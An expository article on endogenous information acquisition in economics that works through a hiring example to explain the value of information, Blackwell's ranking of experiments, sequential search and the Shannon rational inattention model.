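# Endogenous information acquisition: how decision makers choose what information to gather

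## What it means to choose one's information

Endogenous information acquisition is the study of how decision makers choose what to find out before they act. An employer can skim a CV or read it closely, set a test, phone a former manager, or decide immediately. A buyer can ask one shop for its price or ask five. Each further step takes money, time or mental effort, and may lead to a better decision. Economists call something "endogenous" when a model explains it instead of assuming it. Most models of choice under uncertainty assume that the person observes information of a fixed quality. Models of endogenous information instead explain what information the person chooses to gather, and economists have used them to study price setting, investment, hiring and voting.

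### The parts of a decision problem

An employer has one applicant, whom she can hire or reject. These are her *actions*. The *state* is the fact that matters for her decision and that she does not know for sure, which here is whether the applicant is good or bad. The *payoff* is a number for each action in each state: 10 for hiring a good applicant, −10 for hiring a bad one, and 0 for rejecting either. Her *prior* is the probability she gives to "good" before she learns anything.

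A *signal* is anything the employer observes that bears on the state, such as a pass or a fail on a test. An *information structure* gives the probability of each signal in each state. Many papers call it a Blackwell experiment, after the statistician David Blackwell. For example, if a test is right 80% of the time for good and bad applicants alike, a good applicant passes with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.2. The employer chooses the information structure when she decides which test to set and how carefully to mark it, but she can't choose which signal it produces.

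After seeing the result, she uses Bayes' rule to revise her prior into a *posterior*. If her prior is 0.7, the probability of a pass is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. Good applicants account for 0.56 of that, so a pass raises her belief to 0.56/0.62, or about 0.90. A fail has probability 0.38 and lowers her belief to 0.14/0.38, or about 0.37. The average of the two posteriors, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.7, the same as her prior. This equality holds for every information structure, so no one can choose a test expecting it to make them more optimistic on average.

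### What information is worth

The value of information is the highest expected payoff a person can get by acting on the posteriors, minus the highest they can get by acting on the prior alone. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (De Lara, 2026) states this standard definition, which the hiring numbers illustrate.

With a prior of 0.5, hiring at once yields 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0, the same as rejecting. With perfect information, the employer hires good applicants and rejects bad ones, which yields 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so perfect information is worth 5. With the 80% test, she hires after a pass. Good applicants who pass make up 0.4 of all cases and bad applicants who pass make up 0.1, so she expects 0.4 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 3, and the test is worth 3.

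At a prior of 0.7, hiring without the test yields an expected 7 − 3 = 4. Following the test yields 0.56 × 10 − 0.06 × 10 = 5, so the test is worth only 1.

If the employer's initial belief is 0.85, hiring at once yields 8.5 − 1.5 = 7. A failed test would lower that belief to 0.17/0.29, or about 0.59, which is still above one half, so she would hire anyway. If she turned away everyone who failed, she would earn 0.68 × 10 − 0.03 × 10 = 6.5, less than the 7 she gets by hiring at once. The test is worth nothing to her because neither result would change her decision.

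| Prior that the applicant is good | Best payoff without information | Value of perfect information | Value of the 80% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 7 | 1.5 | 0 |

The values in the table follow from the shape of the employer's best payoff. If p is the probability that the applicant is good, hiring is worth 20p − 10 and rejecting is worth 0, so the best payoff is zero up to p = 0.5 and then rises in a straight line. Information spreads the employer's belief out around her prior. This raises her expected payoff if her belief can end up on either side of the kink at 0.5, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. For the 80% test, the value is 8 − 10p for priors between 0.5 and 0.8, and zero from 0.8 upwards. De Lara uses the same shape in the general case. The best payoff is the upper edge of a set of straight lines, one for each action, so it can bend upwards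 but never downwards, and the value of information (before any cost) is therefore never negative.

De Lara's main result is that every information structure is worth at least as much in one decision problem as in another exactly when the first problem is equivalent to the second plus a separate decision, with the two payoffs added together. Doubling all the payoffs in the hiring example meets this condition because it is equivalent to making the same decision twice. Adding an option to the existing decision may not. If the employer could promote an internal candidate for a certain payoff of 10, every test of the outside applicant would become worthless.

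### Why most information structures have no ranking

Only some tests can be ranked in a way that holds for every job and every employer. Blackwell showed that one information structure is at least as good as another in every decision problem exactly when someone could produce the other from it by adding noise, where the noise may depend on the signal but not on the state. Suppose a second test is right 95% of the time, and a clerk reverses one result in six at random. The reported results are then right with probability 0.95 × 5/6 + 0.05 × 1/6 = 0.8, which makes them equivalent to the 80% test, so no employer has a reason to prefer the 80% test to the 95% test at the same price.

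One half of the theorem is easy to see, because whoever holds the better test could add the noise herself and then do whatever she would have done with the worse one. The other half is harder, because the proof has to construct the noise from how the tests perform in decision problems. Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, proves it with a game in which one player picks a decision rule and the other picks the noise, and the equilibrium gives the required noise. He also restates the ranking in terms of beliefs, with the better test spreading the posteriors further apart without changing their average.

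Instead of the 80% test, the employer could use a background check that all good applicants and half of bad applicants pass. At a prior of 0.5, the check is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, less than the test's 3. At 0.7, the check is worth more than the test, 1.5 against 1. At 0.85, the check is still worth 0.75, while the test is worth nothing. The more inclined an employer is to hire, the stronger the evidence she needs to change her mind, and a failed check proves that the applicant is bad.

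*Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) shows that with only two states, such comparisons depend on two kinds of error. The test wrongly fails 20% of good applicants and wrongly passes 20% of bad ones, while the check wrongly fails no good applicants and wrongly passes 50% of bad ones. Börgers gives a version that one can compute. Starting from even odds, one picks a cutoff belief and calculates how far the posterior falls below it on average, counting zero whenever the posterior lies above it. The better structure must score at least as high at every cutoff. At 0.5 the test scores 0.15 and the check 0.125, but at 0.2 the test scores 0 and the check 0.05, so neither is better overall. Each cutoff corresponds to an employer who needs that much confidence before she hires, and one structure ranks above another only if all these employers agree. Most pairs can't be ranked because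 at least one employer disagrees, and with more than two states the ranking must hold for more kinds of decision.

Which of two tests is better usually depends on what the test is for, so any theory of what information people gather has to include what they plan to do with it.

### Choosing first and acting second

In their review of the field, *Rational Inattention*, Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021) divide the problem into two stages. In the first, a person picks an information structure, receives a signal, bears the cost of the information and forms her posterior. In the second, she takes the action with the highest expected payoff given that posterior. To solve the problem, one works backwards. An employer, for example, has to work out what she would do after each possible test result before she can tell whether the test is worth setting.

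An example from the literature is a manager who sets a price without fully knowing market conditions. With perfect information, she would set one price for each market condition. With noisy information of a fixed kind, each condition leads to a spread of prices, which the modeller has set in advance. When the manager chooses her information, she in effect chooses the spread. She still makes mistakes, but she can influence which ones. For instance, she may price more accurately when demand is low.

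The *gross payoff* is the expected payoff from the action before the cost of information is subtracted, and the *net payoff* is what remains afterwards. At a prior of 0.7, the 80% test gives a gross payoff of 5. If the test costs 2, the net payoff is 3, which is less than the 4 from hiring at once, so the employer should skip it. At a prior of 0.5, the same test, again at a cost of 2, gives her a net payoff of 1, compared with 0 without it, so she should set it. Subtracting the cost in this way assumes that the burden of learning is separate from the enjoyment of the prize. Caplin (2016) notes in *Measuring and Modeling Attention* that all theories of costly information, from the theory of search onwards, have made this assumption.

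Some economists define *rational inattention* more broadly than others. In these models, a person chooses an information structure to maximise expected payoff minus the cost of information. Caplin lets that cost be physical, mental or monetary, reasoning that paying for a report does not guarantee that anyone absorbs it. Maćkowiak and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for the limited ability to process information that is already freely available. The mathematics is much the same under both definitions, but the definition affects which costs are plausible.

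Modelling the choice of information as an extra stage is useful when circumstances change. If the employer ends up using the 80% test, a modeller could simply assume that test. Maćkowiak and colleagues concede that for a person deciding alone this would give the same outcomes, as long as nothing else changes. Suppose the prior is 0.5, the 80% test costs 1 and the 95% test costs 3. The gross payoffs are 3 and 4.5, so the net payoffs are 2 and 1.5, and the employer picks the 80% test. If all the hiring payoffs double, the gross payoffs become 6 and 9 and the net payoffs 5 and 6, so she switches to the 95% test. The share of bad applicants whom she hires drops from 20% to 5%. A model that held her information fixed would predict no change, because doubling every payoff does not alter the right response to a pass or a fail.

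Whether attention is fixed or chosen can change policy advice. Paciello and Wiederholt (2016) study how a central bank should act when managers pay limited attention to the overall economy. If that attention is fixed, the bank should fully stabilize prices only in response to shocks that would cause efficient fluctuations under perfect information. If managers choose their attention, the bank should also fully stabilize prices in response to shocks that would cause inefficient fluctuations under perfect information.

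One objection to the theory is that a person who lacks the capacity to study one applicant properly can hardly have the capacity to work out the best way of studying applicants. Maćkowiak and colleagues answer that the theory describes people as if they had solved this problem, and that it suits decisions people make repeatedly, such as those of a personnel manager who reads hundreds of CVs a day and has learned where to look. They do not expect it to fit a driver who has a moment to react when the car in front bursts a tyre. This distinction seems fair, and it means the theory is least applicable to new, hurried, one-off choices.

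### From ammunition tests to attention

The idea that a decision maker should choose how much evidence to gather took mathematical form during the Second World War. The US Navy was comparing two projectile designs, and the standard advice was to fix the number of paired firings in advance, say at 1,000, and then count which design had won more. A Navy captain complained that a seasoned officer could often see the answer after a few hundred rounds. Coleman's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* retells how Friedman and W. Allen Wallis, then government statisticians at Columbia University, failed to solve the problem and took it to their colleague Abraham Wald. According to Wallis's recollections in Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020), Wald at first expected tests that could stop early to be weaker than existing ones. A day later he telephoned to say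 that they were stronger and that he knew how to construct them.

The literature on sequential sampling grew out of Wald's rule, which is to decide after every observation whether to accept a hypothesis, reject it or continue sampling. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that this rule needs the fewest observations on average among all tests with the same error rates. Arrow, Blackwell and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, extended the approach to a choice among several actions, with a loss for acting wrongly and a cost of sampling. Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) treated the design of the experiment as part of the decision problem.

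Economists came to the question by studying prices. In *The Economics of Information*, Stigler (1961) reported that Chicago dealers quoted prices from $2,350 to $2,515 for an identical Chevrolet, and he took the spread as a measure of buyers' ignorance. In his simplest example, half the sellers ask $2 and half ask $3. A buyer who asks one seller expects to pay $2.50. Asking two lowers the expected price to $2.25, and asking a third lowers it by only another 12.5 cents. The buyer should stop when the cost of one more enquiry equals the expected saving. Caplin credits Stigler with the first model in which ignorance is optimal. Stigler's buyer fixes the number of enquiries beforehand, as the Navy's statisticians had done. Stigler (1984) remarked that most later economists preferred the sequential approach.

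Herbert Simon shifted the focus from the cost of searching shops to the cost of taking in information. In the 1950s he had described people who stop at the first satisfactory option. In a 1971 essay, which Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) quotes at length, he argued that information uses up its recipients' attention and that they bear most of its cost. He suggested that his friends work out what the *New York Times* cost them, including the hours they spent reading it.

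Simon offered no equation for this scarcity. Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, took one from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. In his model, people's actions can depend on what they observe only through a channel of limited capacity. Mutual information, the expected fall in uncertainty from a signal, measures how much passes through. Stigler's buyer could choose how many prices to learn, but each enquiry revealed one price exactly. Sims limits only the total amount of information and lets people choose how to use it. In the 2003 model a person divides attention among several sources of random change; in later work Sims put more weight on the form that the information takes. *Rational Inattention: A Research Agenda* objected that economists had often assumed a bell-shaped curve for the uncertainty that remains after learning, even where no sensible person would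 choose one, and derived the best shape for a household deciding how much to save. An employer with the same freedom could choose any table of signal probabilities within her capacity, instead of picking from a short list of tests.

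## Deciding what information the person can choose from

A model of how a person chooses information must specify what information is available to them. Economists usually do this in one of four ways. They let the person pay a fee to see a given signal, choose the precision of a noisy signal, inspect options one at a time, or pick any information structure.

In the hiring example, a test affects the employer's gross payoff only through the probability that she hires a good applicant and the probability that she hires a bad one. If she follows the 80% test, these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. If that test is the only one for sale, she can have this pair or decide without a test. If she can choose the accuracy of a test that is equally reliable for good and bad applicants, she can also have 0.7 and 0.3, or 0.9 and 0.1, but the two probabilities always add up to 1. If she can choose any information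 structure, she can have any pair, including the 1 and 0.5 of the background check. Inspection is a different kind of problem because there are several options and she has to decide in what order to look at them.

### Paying a fee for a given signal

Suppose the 80% test costs 1.5. For priors p between 0.5 and 0.8, its value is 8 − 10p, as before, which is more than 1.5 if p is below 0.65. For priors below 0.5, the employer would otherwise reject the applicant and get 0, so the test is worth what she earns by following it, 8p − 2(1 − p) = 10p − 2. This is more than 1.5 if p is above 0.35. She therefore buys the test if p is between 0.35 and 0.65 and acts on her prior otherwise. Doubling all the payoffs doubles the test's value but leaves the fee at 1.5, so the range widens to between 0.275 and 0.725.

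*Making Information More Valuable* (Whitmeyer, 2022) gives a general rule for such changes, based on the difference between the person's best payoff at each belief after the change and before it. If this difference, plotted against the belief, is convex (never bends downwards), every information structure is worth at least as much as before, and the person has no reason to switch to a strictly less informative one. If it bends downwards somewhere, the person will learn less for some prior and some cost of information.

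Whitmeyer applies the rule to a doctor treating an injured hand, which may be sprained, broken, or broken with the bone displaced. At first she can only put on a cast or do nothing. If the patient's insurer starts to cover surgery, which is best only when she is confident that the bone is displaced, all information becomes at least as valuable as before. If the insurer instead starts to cover stretching exercises, a cautious treatment for doubtful cases, some information loses value because she can prescribe them without learning more.

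A fee can also make beliefs diverge among people who have access to the same evidence. In an example from *Belief patterns with information processing* (Vaccari, 2024), two people bet on whether A or B is true and win 1 for a correct guess. The first starts with a probability of 0.7 for A, the second with 0.3. Both see a free signal that is right 60% of the time, and can pay 0.1 to see another that is right 80% of the time. If the free signal favours A, their probabilities for A rise to 0.78 and 0.39. The first person would now pay at most 0.02 for the paid signal and the second up to 0.19, so only the second buys it. If the paid signal favours B, the second person's probability for A falls to 0.14. The gap between them has then grown from 0.4 to 0.64, although both have applied Bayes' rule correctly. An observer who overlooked the fee might accuse the first person of confirmation bias.

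The fee model suits cases where someone else has already decided what the signal contains, as with a laboratory test, a credit report or a consultant's standard survey. In many such models, whoever pays the fee learns the state exactly. In the sticky-information model of Mankiw and Reis, which Maćkowiak and colleagues discuss, people receive perfect information from time to time and none in between. This makes it easy to study a whole economy, but the model cannot represent someone who follows the news loosely all year.

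### Choosing how precise a signal to buy

The employer now chooses the accuracy, q, of a symmetric test. At a prior of 0.7, following the test gives a gross payoff of 7q − 3(1 − q), or 10q − 3, and hiring at once gives 4. The test therefore has no value until its accuracy passes 70%. Above that, each percentage point of accuracy adds 0.1, up to a value of 3 for a perfect test. A 65% test is informative, but an applicant who fails it is still good with probability 0.56, so she would hire that applicant anyway.

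Because of the flat stretch, she buys either a perfect test or none if every percentage point of accuracy above 50 costs the same. At 0.05 per point, a 75% test would cost 1.25 and be worth 0.5, while a perfect test would cost 2.5 and be worth 3, so she buys the perfect one. If the price rises above 0.06 per point, she buys nothing. Her choice still jumps if each extra point costs more than the last. Suppose the cost is k(q − 0.5)², where k is a constant of at least 10. The best accuracy is then 0.5 + 5/k and the gain from testing is 25/k − 2, which is positive only if k is below 12.5. She therefore never buys a test that is right less than 90% of the time.

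Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that small amounts of information often have almost no value. Chade and Schlee (2001) restate and extend this theorem in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*. The theorem concerns a family of information structures indexed by a number θ, where θ = 0 means no information. The marginal value of information at θ = 0 is zero if there are finitely many states and signals, the signal probabilities change smoothly as θ rises from 0, and for small θ the best action after every signal stays close to the best action without information.

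This is because a small rise in θ has two effects. It changes how often each signal appears in each state, which makes no difference while every signal leads to the same action. It also lets the person adjust her action to the signal, but a slight adjustment gains almost nothing, because her action was already best for her prior and her beliefs have barely moved. If information is worth anything, its value must therefore rise at an increasing rate over some range. As Chade and Schlee note, demand for information then jumps as its price changes, nobody buys small quantities, and people tend to specialise in producing information. Measuring information in other units does not change these results, because the cost has to be restated in the same units.

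How little the first units are worth depends on the decision. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* illustrates this with a person deciding whether to insure a valuable object, and for how much, when every policy carries a fixed charge. She is about to learn that the probability of loss is slightly higher or slightly lower than she thought, by an amount ε. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) finds three cases:

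- If she thinks a loss unlikely and has no insurance, the news is worth exactly nothing, because even bad news would not make her insure.
- If she already has insurance, she adjusts her cover a little, and the value is proportional to ε². News half as informative is worth a quarter as much.
- If she is undecided between insuring and not insuring, the value is proportional to ε, since any news settles the matter.

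The employer with a prior of 0.5 is undecided in this sense. Each percentage point of accuracy above 50, including the first, is worth 0.1 to her. The theorem does not apply because her best action jumps as soon as the test is at all informative. *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* gives a condition that also covers undecided people. If the average distance between prior and posterior shrinks faster than θ as θ approaches zero, the first units of information have no marginal value for anyone.

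Whether this problem arises can depend on what the person pays for. Chade and Schlee compare a consumer who samples a product with a firm that varies its price to learn about demand. For the consumer, θ is the number of independent observations. For the firm, it is the distance between its price and a price at which its sales would reveal nothing. Doubling the firm's θ provides as much information as quadrupling the number of observations. If the prior and the noise are both normally distributed with a variance of 1, raising θ from 0 to 0.1 reduces the variance of the consumer's beliefs by about 9%, but the firm's by only 1%. The consumer's first observations can therefore be worth buying even when small price changes aren't worthwhile for the firm.

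Sampling does not guarantee smooth demand either. Chade and Schlee construct a decision in which each further observation is worth more than the last. With finitely many states and actions, however, Moscarini and Smith (2002) show in *The Law of Large Demand for Information* that the marginal value of another independent signal eventually falls exponentially. When signals are cheap, demand is roughly proportional to the absolute value of the log price, so each halving of the price adds about the same number of signals.

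It is natural to assume that people choose precision when they decide on a sample size, the length of an interview, or how many times to repeat a measurement. The assumption is also common in models of managers who set prices and lose profit in proportion to the squared distance from the ideal price. If the ideal price has a bell-shaped prior, each percentage point of variance that the manager removes is worth the same. Maćkowiak and colleagues point out that if the cost of information is also proportional to mutual information, a signal with bell-shaped noise is best even for a manager who can choose any signal, so the modeller can assume such a signal without restricting the manager.

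### Inspecting options one at a time

A person looking for a job, a supplier or a new technology often has several options and can find out exactly what each one offers, at a cost. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) describes these options as closed boxes. Each box has its own opening cost and its own probabilities for the prize inside, and the prizes are independent. The searcher can open boxes in any order, stop when she likes and keep the best prize she has found.

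Weitzman gives each box a *reservation value*: the size of a prize already in hand that would make her indifferent between opening the box and stopping. If c is the opening cost and x the unknown prize, the reservation value z solves

c = E[max(x − z, 0)],

where E stands for the expected value. The right-hand side is the expected improvement on z. The searcher should always open the box with the highest reservation value next, and stop once her best prize exceeds the reservation value of every closed box. The rule is easy to use because each reservation value depends on that box alone.

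Suppose a risky box costs 10 to open and holds 100 with probability 0.5, while a safe box costs 2 and holds 60 with probability 0.9. Otherwise the boxes are empty. Let z be the prize already in hand that would make the decision maker indifferent between stopping and opening a given box. For the risky box, 0.5 × (100 − z) = 10, so z = 80. For the safe box, 0.9 × (60 − z) = 2, so z is about 57.8. She should open the risky box first because its z is higher, even though its expected prize net of cost is only 40, compared with 52 for the safe box.

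Both orders lead to the same expected prize of 77, because either way she ends up with the 100 if it is there and otherwise with whatever the safe box holds, but her costs differ. If she starts with the risky box, she stops whenever she finds 100 and opens the safe box only half the time, so her expected costs are 11 and her expected net payoff is 66. If she starts with the safe box, she opens the risky one even after finding 60, so she always spends 12 and her expected net payoff is 65. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), a survey, gives the same intuition for an example of Weitzman's, in which a searcher who began with the box that looks better would open the other one next whatever she found.

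In Weitzman's original example, a research department can develop either of two technologies. One has a lower cost, a shorter delay, a higher expected saving, a better worst case and a smaller variance, but the department should still start with the other because it has a one-in-five chance of a very large saving. Only prizes above the reservation value affect when a box should be opened, because the reason to open it now is the chance of ending the search.

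The rule is fragile, as Weitzman stresses. If the searcher has time for only one box, she should open the safe one. If the contents of one box are a clue to the contents of another, the best order can become very complicated. The rule also relies on the assumption that she must open a box before taking its contents. If she could take the safe box unopened, she would open the risky box first and, if it was empty, take the safe one without paying the 2, for a net payoff of 67. The employer in the hiring example can likewise hire an applicant without a test.

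Inspection models also differ in whether the person can return to a source. *Feasible Search Behavior* (2026) lets her sample each source only once, which keeps the analysis fairly tractable. When she also chooses the order, it finds no robust connection between the information structure and how long she searches, so an observer may learn little about how informative the sources are from the number that people consult.

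### Choosing any information structure

When a person can choose any information, the best choice is often simple. An employer deciding whether to hire or reject an applicant needs at most two signals, one leading to each action, because finer distinctions would add to the cost without changing what she does.

Flexibility changes the result about small amounts of information. At a prior of 0.7, the employer could use a check that exposes one bad applicant in ten and passes everyone else. It exposes 3% of all applicants and saves her 10 on each one exposed, so it is worth 0.3 per applicant. The symmetric 65% test is worth nothing at this prior, although its mutual information is about the same (0.038, compared with 0.037 for the check). Giving a perfect test to one applicant in ten, chosen at random, would also be worth 0.3 per applicant.

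Mixing structures at random in this way removes the flat stretch. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, measures information by the expected distance between posterior and prior, for a wide class of distance measures that includes the fall in entropy. If the person always gets the best structure for a given amount of information, the first unit has a positive value and each further unit is worth no more than the one before. If she always gets the worst structure, and has finitely many actions, the first units are worthless at almost every prior. Radner and Stiglitz's result therefore depends largely on restricting which structures the person can choose. Chade and Schlee agree that it emerges only when the modeller severely limits them. Someone who can choose freely among structures may still choose to learn nothing, since the first unit can cost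 more than it is worth.

Maćkowiak and colleagues argue for flexibility, mainly because restrictions on information are often arbitrary and can drive a model's conclusions. If shoppers must discover prices one shop at a time, an argument by Peter Diamond implies that every shop charges the monopoly price. If they can instead compare several shops at once, though imperfectly, shops charge a mark-up that rises with the cost of information. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model of a financial market, an investor can only pay to see an asset's return or not see it, and so cannot learn about an index of several assets. Flexible choice leaves the modeller less discretion. It is also realistic for much of what people look up online, read in a structured CV or learn from an adviser, because they can largely decide what to ask.

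The same review gives the best counterexample, which comes from Sims. A prospector who wants to know whether a field has oil must drill a test well, and the drilling is the main cost. In a flexible model, he could instead buy a cheap signal that rules out one dry field in ten, so the model could predict a little learning where a real prospector either drills or does not. A flea market buyer, who can judge an object only by its exterior, has a similar problem. The reviewers concede that both ways of modelling shoppers are somewhat extreme, since outside the internet nobody sees all prices equally easily.

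The counterexample seems decisive for physical evidence but much weaker for information that already exists in readable form. Experiments do not settle the matter in general. *When and what to learn in a changing world* (2025) cites an experiment by Khaw and colleagues that found evidence for both lumpy and flexible attention.

### A guide to choosing

The modeller should start with the information the person can request, and then check whether the model's response to a small fall in stakes is plausible.

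| Situation | Suitable assumption | Typical response when stakes fall slightly |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else has fixed the content: a test well, a credit report | Fee for a given signal | Buys the same signal or none |
| The person controls the amount of evidence but not its kind: a sample size, a repeated measurement | Choice of precision | Buys less, and may drop abruptly to nothing |
| Several separate options, each of which one look reveals: job offers, shops, competing technologies | Inspection one at a time | Leaves out the least promising options |
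| Plentiful information and freedom to ask any question: news, databases, CVs that one reads every day | Any information structure | Becomes gradually less accurate |

Many situations fall between these rows. Maćkowiak and colleagues suggest starting from the flexible model and adding a constraint for whatever the person can't do. In some models of price setting, for example, a manager can learn about her own firm and the wider economy only through separate signals, even though her best price depends on a combination of the two. A modeller who can't tell which assumption fits can solve the model under two of them to see whether the conclusion changes. With flexible choice, the result also depends on how the cost varies across information structures.

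## Solving the standard rational inattention model

In the standard model of rational inattention, a person can choose any information structure and loses utility in proportion to how much it reduces her uncertainty. Economists call it the Shannon model, after Claude Shannon. Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto (2026) suggest in *Modeling information acquisition* that its main appeal is how easy it is to solve. Small cases need only pen and paper, and larger ones need only a short computer program.

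### Entropy, mutual information and the model

*Entropy* measures how uncertain a belief is. If p is the probability that an applicant is good, the entropy of that belief is

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Entropy is zero when the employer is certain, 0.611 when p is 0.7, and at its highest, 0.693, when p is 0.5. With more than two states, each state adds a term of the same form.

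*Mutual information* is the entropy of the prior minus the expected entropy of the posteriors. At a prior of 0.5, the 80% test moves the employer's belief to 0.8 or 0.2. The prior has an entropy of 0.693 and both posteriors have an entropy of 0.500, so the test's mutual information is 0.693 − 0.500 = 0.193. A perfect test removes all uncertainty, so its mutual information is 0.693.

In the Shannon model, the employer chooses the information structure that maximises her gross payoff minus λ times the mutual information, where λ is the unit cost of information. Suppose λ is 10. The 80% test is worth 3 and costs 1.93, so her net gain is 1.07. A perfect test is worth 5 but costs 6.93. She does best with a test that is right 73.1% of the time, as the solution will show.

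In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, Matějka and McKay (2015) interpret the cost of an information structure as proportional to the expected number of yes-or-no questions it takes, assuming a person can ask any such question and each has the same cost. A question that settles which of two equally likely states is true provides 0.693 units of information, so with λ = 10 each question costs 6.93. The 80% test then takes about 0.28 of a question per applicant. This fraction makes sense only as an average over many applicants, and the proofs from information theory do concern repeated tasks. Whether the measure also suits counting, reading or looking depends on the task.

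### Why one signal per action is enough

Matějka and McKay prove that two signals with different posteriors should never lead to the same action, however many actions there are.

Suppose the prior is 0.5 and a test has three results. Half of all applicants fail, which lowers the employer's belief to 0.2. A quarter pass narrowly, which raises it to 0.7, and a quarter pass easily, which raises it to 0.9. She hires everyone who passes. If the test reported only "pass" or "fail", a pass would raise her belief to 0.8 and she would hire the same people. With λ = 10, the simpler test costs 0.16 less. Merging two signals that produce different beliefs but lead to the same action always lowers the cost, because the entropy curve bends downwards everywhere, so the entropy of an average belief is higher than the average of the entropies.

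Each signal therefore amounts to a recommendation to take one particular action. Instead of choosing signals, the employer can choose how often to take each action in each state. Let μ(ω) be the prior probability of state ω, P(a|ω) the probability of action a in that state, and P(a) the overall probability of the action, which is the average of P(a|ω) weighted by the prior. Mutual information is then

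Σ μ(ω) P(a|ω) ln[P(a|ω)/P(a)],

where the sum runs over all states and actions. If she hires good and bad applicants equally often, every ratio in the formula is 1, every logarithm is 0, and she pays nothing.

### The choice rule

Let u(a,ω) be the payoff of action a in state ω. The person maximises

Σ μ(ω) P(a|ω) {u(a,ω) − λ ln[P(a|ω)/P(a)]},

subject to the probabilities in each state adding up to 1. Consider a small increase in P(a|ω). It adds the term in curly brackets, and it also changes the logarithms. Its direct effect on them, through P(a|ω), lowers the objective by λ, and its indirect effect, through P(a), raises it by λ, so these two effects cancel. Engh (2026), in *A Comment on Rational Inattention with Arbitrary Choice Sets*, points out that, because of this cancellation, the person can treat each state as if it were a separate problem when she considers small changes.

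At the best choice, the term in curly brackets must be the same for every action she takes in a given state. Otherwise she could gain by taking one action slightly more often and another slightly less. Setting the term equal to a constant for each state, solving for P(a|ω) and making the probabilities add up to 1 gives Matějka and McKay's rule:

P(a|ω) = P(a) exp(u(a,ω)/λ) / Z(ω),

where Z(ω) is the sum of P(b) exp(u(b,ω)/λ) over all actions b. In words, the probability of an action in a state is its overall probability times the exponential of its payoff divided by λ, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

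The rule is easiest to use in terms of odds. In any state, the odds of hiring against rejecting equal the overall odds times exp(d/λ), where d is the payoff from hiring minus the payoff from rejecting. With λ = 10, this factor is e, or 2.72, for a good applicant and 1/e, or 0.37, for a bad one. An employer who hires half of all applicants therefore hires 73.1% of the good ones (odds of 2.72 to 1) and 26.9% of the bad ones.

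Payoffs and λ enter the rule only as a ratio, so halving λ has the same effect on choices as doubling every payoff. As λ approaches zero, the person almost always picks the best action. If λ is very high, she acts on her prior alone.

When the person has no way to tell the actions apart beforehand, the overall probabilities are equal and drop out of the formula. This leaves the *multinomial logit*, which economists have long used to describe consumer demand and voting. Suppose applicants differ in quality by degrees, and the employer initially thinks an applicant is as likely to be better than the reject option by any given amount as to be worse by that amount. With λ = 10, she hires an applicant who is better by 1 with probability 0.52, by 20 with probability 0.88, and by 50 with probability 0.99. She is therefore much more likely to make a mistake about a borderline applicant than about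 an outstanding one. These probabilities are the same for any prior that is symmetric in this way.

If one action looks better from the start, the higher overall probability of choosing it works like the same bonus added to its payoff in every state. The bonus changes when the prior, the payoffs or λ change, so a modeller has to recalculate it for each problem.

### Which actions the person ever takes

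The choice rule leaves the overall probabilities open. For each action, one can calculate a score,

S(a) = Σ μ(ω) exp(u(a,ω)/λ) / Z(ω),

where the sum runs over the states. P(a) has to equal the average of P(a|ω), which means that every action the person sometimes takes must have a score of exactly 1. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2019), in *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets, and Stochastic Choice*, supplied the other half of the test, which Engh restates: an action that she never takes must have a score of at most 1. The two conditions together are necessary and sufficient, so a modeller who finds probabilities that meet them has solved the problem. Engh interprets a score above 1 as a sign that the person would gain by taking the action more often.

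Suppose λ is 10 and the employer hires everyone. Z is then 2.718 for good applicants and 0.368 for bad ones. At a prior of 0.85, rejecting has a score of 0.85/2.718 + 0.15/0.368 = 0.72. This is below 1, so she is right to hire everyone without learning. At a prior of 0.7, the score is 1.07, so she should sometimes reject. The score equals 1 at a prior of 0.731, and above that prior she hires everyone without learning.

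The conditions can rule out an action that would be best without information. Suppose the prior is 0.5 and the employer can also offer a trial contract, worth 4 if the applicant is good and −3 if bad. Without information, the contract has an expected payoff of 0.5, compared with 0 for hiring or rejecting. But if she uses the 73.1% test, the contract has a score of only 0.94, so she never offers it. Once she has learned something about an applicant, she prefers to hire or reject outright.

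In an example from Matějka and McKay, a commuter can take a train with a certain payoff of 0.5 or one of two buses, each equally likely to be fast (a payoff of 1) or slow (a payoff of 0). With λ = 0.4, the conditions imply that she never takes the train if the correlation between the buses' speeds is below about −0.31. At that correlation, both buses are slow 17% of the time. She uses her attention to find out which bus is faster, even though the train would be the best choice when both are slow.

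People in the Shannon model often use only a few of the actions open to them. Maćkowiak and colleagues give the example of a seller who could charge any price but alternates between a regular price and a sale price. The choice rule implies that, as long as payoffs are finite, a person takes each action with positive probability either in every state or in none. An employer who rejects some applicants will therefore sometimes reject a good one if information has any cost, however small.

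### The hiring example solved

With two states and two actions, the quickest method is to solve for the posteriors. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a state given an action is μ(ω) exp(u(a,ω)/λ)/Z(ω). Comparing two actions in the same state, μ(ω) and Z(ω) cancel, which leaves

P(ω|a) / P(ω|b) = exp([u(a,ω) − u(b,ω)]/λ).

Let h be the employer's belief that an applicant is good when she hires, and r her belief when she rejects. With λ = 10, the conditions are h = e × r for the good state and 1 − h = (1 − r)/e for the bad state. The solution is h = e/(1 + e) = 0.731 and r = 1/(1 + e) = 0.269.

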